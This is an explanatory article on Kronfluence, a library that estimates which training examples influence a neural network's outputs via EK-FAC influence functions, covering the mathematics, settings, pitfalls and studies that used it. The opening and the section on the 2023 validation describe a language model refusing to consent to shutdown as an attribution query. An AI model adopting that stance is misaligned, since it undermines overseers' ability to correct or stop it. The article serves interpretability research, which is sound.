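# Kronfluence: a PyTorch library for computing influence functions on large neural networks

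## What Kronfluence computes and how EK-FAC works

Kronfluence is an open-source library for PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks. Given a trained model and one of its outputs, it estimates how much each training example contributed to that output. Researchers call this task training data attribution and call the output the query. A query might be a language model's statement that it does not want to be shut down. The LessWrong post *influence functions why what and how* uses this example to explain why attribution matters. The model may have generalised that staying switched on is a good strategy for pursuing some goal, or its training corpus may have contained many texts in which AIs ask not to be shut down. Ranking the training texts by their estimated influence on the statement provides evidence about which explanation is correct.

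The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models. This takes a full training run for every example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) judged this prohibitively slow for the networks of their day, and a single pretraining run of a large language model now costs millions of dollars. They instead used influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that estimates, without retraining, how the trained model's parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more in training.

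Juhan Bae, a researcher at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, started Kronfluence in 2024. The repository, catalogued as *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2024), dates from 12 March 2024. Omkar Dige contributed profiling and multi-GPU utilities, and Adil Asif advised on the structure of the multi-GPU code. An early README, preserved in a copy of the *Kronfluence* repository, lists all three as main contributors and includes a warning that the project has no stable release yet. The later README in the main repository omits the warning and lists a stable version to install. The code is licensed under Apache 2.0.

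The method comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), a collaboration between Toronto and the AI company Anthropic on which Bae was a lead author. That team analysed Anthropic's own language models, and Kronfluence lets anyone run the same kind of calculation on their own models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) describes Kronfluence as the official implementation of the 2023 work and dates the library's release to 17 July 2024, four months after the repository opened.

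### From reweighting an example to a score

Let $\bar L(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, and $\theta^\star$ the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example, $z_m$, whose own loss is $L(z_m,\theta)$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \big[\bar L(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)\big]$$

At the minimum the gradient of this objective is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

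$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+g_m=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g_m$$

Here $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate $-g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$, where $g_q$ is the query's gradient. The influence score is this rate with its sign reversed:

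$$\text{score}(m,q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$$

With this convention, a positive score means that extra weight on the training example lowers the query's loss. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the predicted rise in the query's loss is the score divided by $N$. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so a positive value in their paper means that extra weight on the example raises the loss.

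Without $H^{-1}$, the formula reduces to the gradient dot product, which rates a training example by how closely its gradient lines up with the query's. The inverse Hessian also accounts for the loss on the rest of the data, giving an example more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that hardly changes that loss. Koh and Liang tested this on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, but when they included it, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

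In practice, one computes $H^{-1}g_q$ once for each query and then takes its dot product with every training gradient, which avoids repeating the computationally intensive multiplication by $H^{-1}$ for each training example.

### What replaces the Hessian in a neural network

The derivation assumes a single minimum and a model that has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good minima, which makes $H$ singular. Engineers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, and $H$ can then have negative eigenvalues. In such cases the formula has no clear meaning, even where a computer can evaluate it.

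Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why influence estimates for neural networks so often disagree with retraining. They split the disagreement into five parts. Two are errors in the estimate, caused by the linear approximation and the inexact solution of the matrix equation. Both were small, for most networks at least ten times smaller than the rest. Most of the disagreement came from three differences in what the two methods measure. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum, whereas an influence function describes a small change to the existing model. Damping, the usual numerical safeguard, holds the parameters near their current values. Retraining a model that had not finished training also trains it for longer, which changes the parameters for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. Bae and colleagues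 argue that, on this last point, the influence estimate is more useful than retraining.

They therefore defined the quantity that the estimates do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training actually stopped and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, it is

$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

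The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. It takes the loss at the new output and subtracts the straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For losses that are convex in the output, such as cross-entropy, it is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. The PBRF thus describes a model that adjusts to the extra weight on $z_m$ while keeping both its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. At $\epsilon=0$ the stopping point $\theta^s$ is the exact minimum, finished training or not, so the earlier derivation goes through. It yields the same score with a different matrix in the middle:

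$$\text{score}(m,q)=g_q^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the average of $J_i^\top C_iJ_i$ over the training examples, where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and $C_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ is the Hessian one would get if the outputs depended linearly on the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, and the damping $\lambda$, a small positive number, raises every eigenvalue above zero, so the inverse always exists.

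*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that this score is the exact influence for the PBRF, but still a linear estimate of the effect of a finite change. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the PBRF as a classical answer to the original formula's poor performance. With this change of target, the score no longer accounts for large reorganisations during training. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss the formation of complex circuits, because such learning requires several weight matrices to change together nonlinearly.

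In practice, one estimates $G$ through the Fisher information matrix by drawing a label for each training input from the model's predicted distribution, computing the gradient of the loss on that label, and averaging the outer products of these gradients. For a language model with a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, the result equals $G$, provided the loss is summed over tokens rather than averaged. Using the actual labels from the data gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, whose properties Grosse and colleagues call less favourable. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses the empirical Fisher anyway, arguing that its analysis needs only the ranking of training sentences and not the size of their scores. This only partly justifies the choice, because a different curvature matrix can also change the ranking.

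### K-FAC: two small matrices for each layer

$G$ has a row and a column for every parameter in the network, so for a model of useful size it is too large to store, let alone invert. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced a compact substitute, K-FAC, to speed up training. Researchers also use it to compute influence functions.

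Take one linear layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. It multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $s=Wa$. (A bias term only adds a constant 1 to the input.) Backpropagation delivers the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, $\delta$. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the outer product $\delta a^\top$, or, with its columns stacked into one long vector, the Kronecker product $a\otimes\delta$. The layer's share of the curvature matrix is the average of this vector times its own transpose:

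$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. This is exact if the layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients, which is only approximately true in a real network. K-FAC also treats gradients in different layers as uncorrelated, so the full matrix has one block per layer and zeros everywhere else. The influence score is then a sum of layer scores, so a researcher can see how much each layer contributed.

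The sample classifier in the library's README has a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. Leaving out biases, the exact block for that layer has about 1.1 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have about a million each. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so only $A$ and $S$ need to be inverted. If $V$ is the query gradient arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, the undamped K-FAC inverse turns it into $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

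### The eigenvalue correction

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, saw that K-FAC's directions are better than its magnitudes. Write the eigendecompositions of the two small matrices as $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$. K-FAC then amounts to

$$A\otimes S=(Q_A\otimes Q_S)(\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S)(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top$$

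The eigenvectors $Q_A\otimes Q_S$ set the directions along which the method rescales a gradient. The eigenvalues set the amount of rescaling, and K-FAC forces each of them to be an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. The layer has only $MP$ of these products, one per weight, so it is affordable to measure each one separately. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and puts measured values in the middle:

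$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top,\qquad \Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top(a\otimes\delta)\big)_i^2\Big]$$

Each entry of $\Lambda$ is the average squared size of the gradients along one eigenvector. George and colleagues proved that no other diagonal matrix in that basis gives a smaller sum of squared errors from the true block. EK-FAC therefore approximates the block at least as well as K-FAC by this measure. They add that a more accurate matrix does not guarantee a more accurate product of its inverse and a gradient, which influence scores depend on.

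Applying the damped inverse takes three steps, none of which builds the large matrix:

1. Rotate the query gradient into the eigenbasis: $V'=Q_S^\top VQ_A$.
2. Divide each entry of $V'$ by the matching entry of $\Lambda$ plus the damping $\lambda$.
3. Rotate back: multiply the result by $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right.

The eigendecompositions take the most computation, but they need to be computed only once per model. The library stores the fitted matrices, eigenvectors and eigenvalues, called factors, and reuses them for every later query.

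In a language model, the same weights process every token, so a sequence's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens $T$ if these terms were unrelated, and to $T^2$ if they were identical. For real text, the growth is somewhere in between and varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that tokens may be nearly independent with respect to grammatical role but strongly correlated with respect to topic. They therefore fit $A$ and $S$ as though tokens were independent, then measured $\Lambda$ from the full summed gradients, which gives each direction the right magnitude even where the directions themselves are imperfect.

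### A layer with two training examples

A layer with two inputs, one output and two training examples is small enough to work out by hand. The calculation uses the gradients observed on the data, without damping.

| | Input $a$ | Output gradient $\delta$ | Weight gradient | K-FAC score | EK-FAC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Example 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 1 |

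The exact curvature matrix is the average of each weight gradient's outer product with itself. For the two gradients, these products are diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 4), so the matrix is diag(2, 2).

K-FAC averages inputs and output gradients separately. The input matrix $A$ is the average of diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 1), which is diag(2, 0.5). The output matrix $S$ is a single number, 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. Their product is diag(5, 1.25). K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent, but in these data the large input always comes with the small output gradient, so K-FAC overestimates the curvature along the first weight and underestimates it along the second.

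For a query gradient of (1, 1), K-FAC scores the first example at 2/5 = 0.4 and the second at 2/1.25 = 1.6, which makes the second look four times as influential. EK-FAC starts from the same eigenvectors, which here are the two coordinate axes, and measures the average squared gradient along each. Both averages are 2, so the corrected matrix is diag(2, 2) and each example scores 2/2 = 1.

EK-FAC recovers the exact matrix in this case only because that matrix happens to be diagonal in K-FAC's eigenbasis. In a real layer, some correlation between the directions remains, and EK-FAC ignores it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the resulting inverse is biased and that EK-FAC alone offers no simple way to reduce the bias with more computation.

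Damping with $\lambda=1$ changes K-FAC's scores to 2/6 and 2/2.25, or about 0.33 and 0.89, which lowers the ratio between them from 4 to about 2.7. More damping reduces the effect of any curvature matrix, and the ranking approaches that of the gradient dot product. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of the average entry of $\Lambda$.

### The validation of 2023

Before EK-FAC, the standard way to apply the inverse was LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that Koh and Liang had introduced to influence functions. LiSSA starts from the query gradient and refines it over many steps, sometimes thousands for an accurate result. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the procedure must be repeated for every new query. Grosse and colleagues tested whether EK-FAC could match LiSSA's accuracy with less computation. They used the PBRF as the reference instead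 of retraining, which would have taken too much computation and, according to Bae and colleagues, is not what influence functions approximate.

Their small-scale tests covered five datasets. They trained networks with two hidden layers on the regression datasets Concrete and Energy and the image datasets MNIST and FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained a ResNet-20, a convolutional network. For each dataset, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on a randomly chosen test example, and compared the estimates with the results of optimising the PBRF objective directly. They repeated this with ten different test examples. They also tested five queries on a language model with 810 million parameters, using a long run of optimisation steps to approximate the exact PBRF.

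EK-FAC and LiSSA consistently correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did, and EK-FAC was competitive with LiSSA. Grosse and colleagues plotted the correlations and running times but did not give the numerical values. They describe EK-FAC as orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over ten queries, even counting the time to fit the factors, and elsewhere more cautiously as at least ten times faster. The speed advantage depends on the number of queries, because LiSSA repeats its full computation for each one.

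The experiment shows that EK-FAC is a good way to compute the damped Gauss-Newton score. Grosse and colleagues left open whether the PBRF captures what one wants to know about training, but they also ran a check that does not depend on it. Using the 810-million-parameter model, they ranked 100,000 training sequences with both EK-FAC and the gradient dot product, by influence on the completion "the Consumer Price Index" to a sentence about how economists measure inflation. Shared keywords are a crude sign of relevance, but 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained keywords from the query, compared with 10 of the top 50 from the gradient dot product, which ranked a text about damaged cars first.

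The largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model to which anyone had previously applied influence functions. To fit the factors in memory, the team split each of the matrices $A$ and $S$ into two blocks and ignored the correlations between the blocks. They scored only the weights of the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and left out attention. They studied pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned into assistants. For most queries they scanned at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

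One query was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a passage of fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew as they prepare to leave it behind. Grosse and colleagues took this and similar results as evidence that the models were imitating their training text rather than doing sophisticated planning. They called the evidence weak because no single sequence would stand out if a model had learned to plan from a great many examples.

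## Running an analysis: steps, settings and common errors

With Kronfluence, a short script can run the calculation of Grosse and colleagues. The newest release in the package listing is version 1.0.1. An older PyPI page describes version 0.0.2, and the main calls in its sample script match those in the July 2024 README. The README adds a table of the PyTorch features the library supports, including mixed precision and the two multi-GPU modes.

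Suppose a researcher has fine-tuned a chat model with one billion parameters on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, and the model now gives bad medical advice. The researcher has collected 50 bad answers and wants to know which training pairs contributed to them. Once the model and data are loaded, the analysis looks like this:

```python
model = prepare_model(model=chat_model, task=task)
analyzer = Analyzer(analysis_name="medical", model=model, task=task)
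analyzer.fit_all_factors(factors_name="final_checkpoint", dataset=pairs)
analyzer.compute_pairwise_scores(
    scores_name="bad_answers",
    factors_name="final_checkpoint",
    query_dataset=answers,
    train_dataset=pairs,
    per_device_query_batch_size=5,
)
scores = analyzer.load_pairwise_scores(scores_name="bad_answers")
```

### What each step does

The researcher writes the `Task`, which defines how to compute the training loss, what to measure on each query and which layers to track. The training loss should match the one used in fine-tuning, except that it must be summed, not averaged. The measurement can be the loss on the bad answer or another differentiable number, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of a bad answer and a good one.

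A gap of this kind depends on length, because every extra token lowers a sequence's total log-probability. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on language models, considered dividing by length, but this replaced the bias with one that depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Using answers of similar length avoids most of the problem.

`prepare_model` wraps the tracked layers so the library can record their inputs and output gradients. The `Analyzer` then runs the two compute-heavy stages and saves their results under the names given in the script.

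`fit_all_factors` goes through the training data once to fit $A$ and $S$ for each layer, then computes their eigenvectors. For EK-FAC it makes a second pass to measure $\Lambda$. Eigendecomposition time grows with the cube of a layer's width, so a layer twice as wide takes about eight times as long.

The saved factors can be larger than the model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Kronfluence as a baseline for its own attribution method, and the factors for Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, took up 41 GiB. Most of this comes from the wide layers. A layer with 2,560 inputs and 10,240 outputs has 26 million weights, but its $S$ matrix alone has 105 million entries. The library stores about 249 million numbers for that layer, including both matrices, their eigenvectors and $\Lambda$.

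`compute_pairwise_scores` applies the damped inverse to the gradients of a batch of queries and keeps the results in memory while it goes through the training set, so each new batch requires another pass. The output is a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example, here 50 by 20,000.

New queries, a new measurement or a different damping value need only this second stage, since none of them affects the factors. A new checkpoint, a different training loss or an additional layer requires fitting the factors again. It is sensible to give each checkpoint its own `factors_name`, because factors from one checkpoint usually have the right shape for another, and PyTorch would raise no error if a script used them with the wrong checkpoint.

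### Choosing the curvature matrix

Kronfluence offers four curvature strategies. Identity gives the gradient dot product, so it needs no fitting and makes a useful baseline. Diagonal keeps one number per weight and ignores correlations between weights. K-FAC needs one pass through the data and EK-FAC needs two.

The second pass may not always be worth the extra computation. *Under the Influence* measured the share of relevant examples among each method's top ten, averaged over four linguistic phenomena. With a damping setting of 0.01 and compressed gradients, EK-FAC reached 55.4% and K-FAC 55.0%, and the paper concludes that this gap is too small to justify the second pass. This was a retrieval test on one model, and K-FAC's eigenvalue errors could matter more in other settings. Since the pass is run only once for all later queries, EK-FAC remains the safer choice unless fitting takes up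 most of the available compute.

The Fisher matrix also requires a choice of labels. The standard version uses labels sampled from the model, so the training loss in the `Task` needs a mode that samples them. An exact calculation would avoid the randomness, but it is too slow for language models. In curvlinops, another PyTorch library for curvature matrices, the exact option takes one backward pass per output dimension, or 50,000 passes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

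Using the observed labels is simpler and avoids the randomness of sampling, but it can underestimate the curvature where the model fits its data well. If the model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.99, the expected squared gradient at the output is 0.0099 with sampled labels, 99 times the 0.0001 with the observed label. The difference may matter less for rankings. In the 2026 grammar study, the two versions ranked training sentences almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.998.

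Fitting does not need the whole training set. *Concept Influence* (2026), which traces traits such as "evil" in fine-tuned models to their training data, used curvlinops and fitted its factors on 5,000 examples by default. If the projected gradients were normally distributed, 5,000 independent examples would estimate each entry of $\Lambda$ to within about 2%. Real gradients have more extreme values, so the error is probably larger. Fitting on two separate subsets and comparing the rankings would show whether the sample is large enough.

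### Layers, damping and precision

An untracked layer contributes nothing to the score, as though training had left it fixed. Researchers often accept this to save memory. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of influential fine-tuning examples, tracked only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers and left Kronfluence's other settings at their defaults. *Concept Influence* tracked only the attention layers, because they performed about as well in its tests and used much less memory. They use less because they are smaller. An attention projection with 2,560 inputs and outputs needs about 33 million stored numbers, compared with 249 million for the MLP layer described above. In either case, the untracked layers could still matter for a new question. Computing scores for each layer on a few queries would show how much each part contributes.

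The right damping depends on the scale of the eigenvalues. Suppose a layer's eigenvalues average $10^{-3}$, but one direction has an estimated eigenvalue of $10^{-9}$. With damping of $10^{-8}$, the inverse amplifies that direction about 90,000 times more than an average one, so noise in the estimate can dominate the score. Setting the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, as Grosse and colleagues did, reduces the factor to about 11. When damping is too low, the same few training examples typically rank highest for unrelated queries, with very large scores.

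A small damping value is not always harmful. Kreer and colleagues used $10^{-8}$ in their tests on small image classifiers and reported that EK-FAC worked well with the settings provided. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 on small two-layer networks and compared the predictions with the results of retraining. The accuracy of its own method and one variant hardly changed, while the accuracy of two simpler variants changed somewhat more.

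*Simple Influence*, a smaller library that Bae also maintains on GitHub, includes a method that derives the damping from the training schedule. In its simplest form, the damping is $1/(\eta K)$, where $\eta$ is the average learning rate and $K$ is the number of updates. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 over 1,000 updates gives a damping of 0.01. Fewer updates or a lower learning rate give more damping, which fits the idea that the parameters had less opportunity to move. Repeating the scoring stage with ten times more and ten times less damping shows how much the ranking depends on the damping, whatever the starting value.

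Lower numerical precision saves memory but causes more serious errors in some steps than in others. The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent numbers much below $10^{-8}$, so it rounds the square of a gradient of $10^{-5}$ to zero. bfloat16 covers a far wider range but has only about two or three significant digits, so a running sum stops growing once it is a few hundred times larger than the numbers being added. It is therefore safer to use 16 bits for the forward and backward passes and at least 32 for the averages and eigendecompositions. Kreer and colleagues used bfloat16 to reduce memory use in their comparison on the Pythia models.

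### Scores for layers and tokens

By default, Kronfluence summarises the effect of a training example on a query in one number. It can also split this number by layer or by training token, and the parts add up to the total. A token's score comes from the part of the example's gradient that arises at that token's position. Because of attention, that part also includes gradients from the losses on later tokens, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the model learned something from predicting that token.

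Scores are split by token only on the training side. Kreer and colleagues explain that the query is scored as a whole completion, and that scoring its tokens separately would take one pass per token. Their Bayesian method computes all token-to-token scores together, which they present as one of its main advantages.

Scoring a large corpus is slow even for a small model. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) used Kronfluence to compute token-level scores for 100,000 documents, each cut to 300 tokens, on a model with about one billion parameters. Each query took about 16 hours on a single V100, a graphics card from 2017, at a rate of fewer than two documents per second.

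### Fitting the analysis into memory

The query gradients often take up the most memory in the scoring stage. If the researcher tracks all billion weights, one query gradient takes 4 GB in 32-bit precision, and all 50 would take 200 GB. Processing five at a time reduces this to 20 GB but requires ten passes through the training pairs instead of one.

Storing each layer's query gradient as a low-rank approximation, the product of two thin matrices, lets more queries fit in memory. For the layer with 2,560 inputs and 10,240 outputs, a rank of 32 reduces 26 million numbers to about 410,000, a factor of 64. The German AI institute appliedAI reports in its summary of the 2023 paper that scores computed this way correlate highly with the full ones. Comparing the two on a few queries would show whether this holds for a new model.

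A researcher who only needs the training pairs behind the bad answers in general can add up the 50 query gradients and score the sum. The score is linear in the query gradient, so the result equals the sum of the 50 separate scores, apart from rounding. *Concept Influence* does something similar, averaging gradients over the responses that most strongly show a trait. However, one answer with an unusually large gradient can dominate the total, and this method leaves no separate scores to check for this.

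| Option | What it saves | Cost in time | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller query batches | Memory for query gradients | More passes through the training data | None |
| Low-rank query gradients | Memory for query gradients | A matrix decomposition per query and layer | Approximate |
| Aggregated queries | Memory and passes | Very little | Exact total, no separate scores |
| Splitting the layers into partitions | Memory for factors and gradients | Repeated forward and backward passes | None |
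| Splitting the data into partitions | Size of each intermediate result | Little, apart from saving and merging files | None |
| Gradient checkpointing | Memory for activations | About one extra forward pass | None |
| DDP | Time, by dividing examples among GPUs | Some communication | None |
| FSDP | Memory for the model on each GPU | More communication than DDP | None |

"None" here ignores small rounding differences. Partitioning the data also lets an interrupted job resume from the last finished part. FSDP helps when a model is too large for one GPU because it divides the weights among GPUs, whereas DDP keeps a full copy on each.

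### Errors that leave the program running

Most mistakes in a `Task` still produce a complete matrix of plausible numbers. A common one is to average the loss over the batch, because PyTorch's cross-entropy function does so by default. Averaging over $B$ examples shrinks each example's gradient by a factor of $B$ and the curvature by $B^2$. Another EK-FAC implementation on GitHub had the same fault until its developers switched to summing the loss.

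With a batch of 32, the curvature shrinks by a factor of 1,024. An eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$ should be 100 times larger than a damping term of $10^{-8}$, but it ends up ten times smaller, and the scores move towards the gradient dot product. If the final batch contains only eight examples, their scores also come out four times too high relative to the rest. Scoring the same data with two different batch sizes reveals the error, since a correct `Task` gives the same scores apart from rounding.

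A less obvious problem comes from padding tokens, which programs add to shorter texts so that texts of different lengths fit in one batch. The loss normally ignores these tokens, but the matrix $A$ is computed by averaging over layer inputs, including those at padded positions. If three quarters of the positions are padding, $A$ mostly describes padding, and its eigenvectors are poor directions for real text. The library therefore needs the padding mask as well as the correct loss. To check for this problem, one can refit on a small sample with one text per batch, which requires no padding, and compare the results.

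The label mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs often computes the loss only on the answers. If the `Task` also includes the questions, the scores partly measure which training pairs helped the model predict the questions. Labels can also be off by one position, so that the loss measures how well the model predicts the token it has just read. Either error will usually make the loss from the `Task` differ from the loss recorded during fine-tuning, so comparing the two on one batch can reveal the problem in a few minutes.

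Layers can also go untracked by accident. Kronfluence handles PyTorch's `Linear` and `Conv2d` layers, but the Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores its attention and MLP weights in a different class, `Conv1D`. *Simple Influence* has the same limitation, and its GPT-2 example first converts these layers to `Linear`. Without this conversion, an analysis could leave out nearly the whole network. Users can check for missing layers by printing the names of the tracked layers and counting their weights.

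The sample script in the README mistakenly loads the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST twice with `train=True`, so the "evaluation" queries are the training images. Anyone who copies these lines will find that many images are highly influential on themselves, and will compute a 60,000 by 60,000 matrix of scores instead of a 10,000 by 60,000 one.

Self-influence shows which sign convention the scores use. Kreer and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, keep the minus sign that Grosse and colleagues drop, and switching the measurement from loss to log-probability also reverses the sign. When a training example is its own query and the measurement is its training loss, the score $g_m^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m$ cannot be negative, so negative scores in this test mean that the output has the opposite sign.

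### When repeated runs disagree

Kreer and colleagues report that repeating an EK-FAC computation in Kronfluence with the same settings sometimes gave different results. They applied it to Pythia-2.8B, with 400 training sequences and a query from the 2023 study. The query shows an assistant describing its objective function. They think sampled labels are probably the cause, since each fit draws new labels and so produces a slightly different Fisher matrix, but they did not test this. They also do not give the number of repeats or the size of the differences. Neither EK-FAC nor their own method found training sequences that made obvious sense for this query, so the top scores may have been close enough for small changes to reorder them.

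Kronfluence fits factors and computes scores in separate stages, which makes the cause of varying results fairly easy to find. If scoring twice with the same saved factors gives the same result, the variation comes from fitting. Fixing the random seed before each fit, or switching to observed labels, then shows whether label sampling is responsible. By default, curvlinops uses a fixed seed for its sampled labels. If the results still vary, the cause may be low precision or GPU operations that add numbers in a varying order. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but no more accurate. Fitting on more examples reduces the sampling noise, and comparing rankings from several seeds shows which top training examples are stable enough to interpret.

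## Research done with the library, and whether EK-FAC scores predict retraining

Researchers have used Kronfluence mainly to find the training texts behind a language model's answers or habits. It is hard to say how many have done so, because papers that use the library usually cite Grosse et al. (2023), which describes the method, as do some papers that used other code or only discuss influence functions. For example, *Concept Influence* computed its EK-FAC scores with curvlinops, and *Under the Influence* used the K-FAC code in another attribution library, introduced in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026).

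Ruis and colleagues (2024) and Kou and colleagues (2025) both used EK-FAC to study which training data help language models reason. Bae co-authored the Ruis study. A team could use EK-FAC or share an author with Kronfluence without running the library, so papers that name the package are the firmest evidence of adoption.

One of these is a study of benchmark contamination, in which test questions or their sources end up in a model's training data. A common check compares a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) generally found a drop after the cutoff when they made questions by blanking out words in the abstracts of scientific papers, but no consistent drop when a language model wrote questions from the same kind of source.

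Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct and used Kronfluence to rank 10,000 training documents, including those 40. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 31 of 40 cases and in the top three in all of them. For the newly written questions, it ranked first in seven cases and in the top three in ten. They conclude that rewriting a question makes its source much harder to trace. But a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of an abstract word for word, so a keyword search would probably find the source too. The researchers also did not retrain the model without the papers, which would have shown how much its answers depended on them.

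Influence scores did poorly at choosing between whole datasets. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five student models on maths solutions written by 11 teacher models, then checked which measures of the training data predicted a student's accuracy. An influence score, one of their baselines, had an average correlation of 0.11 with accuracy, compared with 0.86 for their own measure. For individual students, its correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.59 in absolute value, so the low average implies that some were positive and others negative. The paper cites Grosse and colleagues, which could refer to either the method or the library.

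### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, published in September 2026, tested whether changing the most influential fine-tuning examples affects a model's abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. One query was how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, and the target answer was that there was not enough information to tell.

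The team fine-tuned four open models, with between one and seven billion parameters, on 64,000 examples each. They then used Kronfluence to score every example by its influence on the log-probability of 300 abstaining answers. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight makes abstention more likely. From each ranking they took the top 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data), which they called "supposedly helpful", and the bottom 1,600, which they called "supposedly harmful".

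They then changed one group at a time and retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with either abstentions or statements of willingness to help. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones did not reliably increase abstention, though both should have if the scores predicted the results of retraining. The effects were unstable during training and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights, and groups of 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce a consistent pattern either.

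Replacing the original answers in the same examples with abstentions had a much stronger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after this change.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
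| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting in the opposite direction reduced abstention, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. With the harmful examples rewritten, 68% of OLMo2-7B's abstentions were justified, down from 77%.

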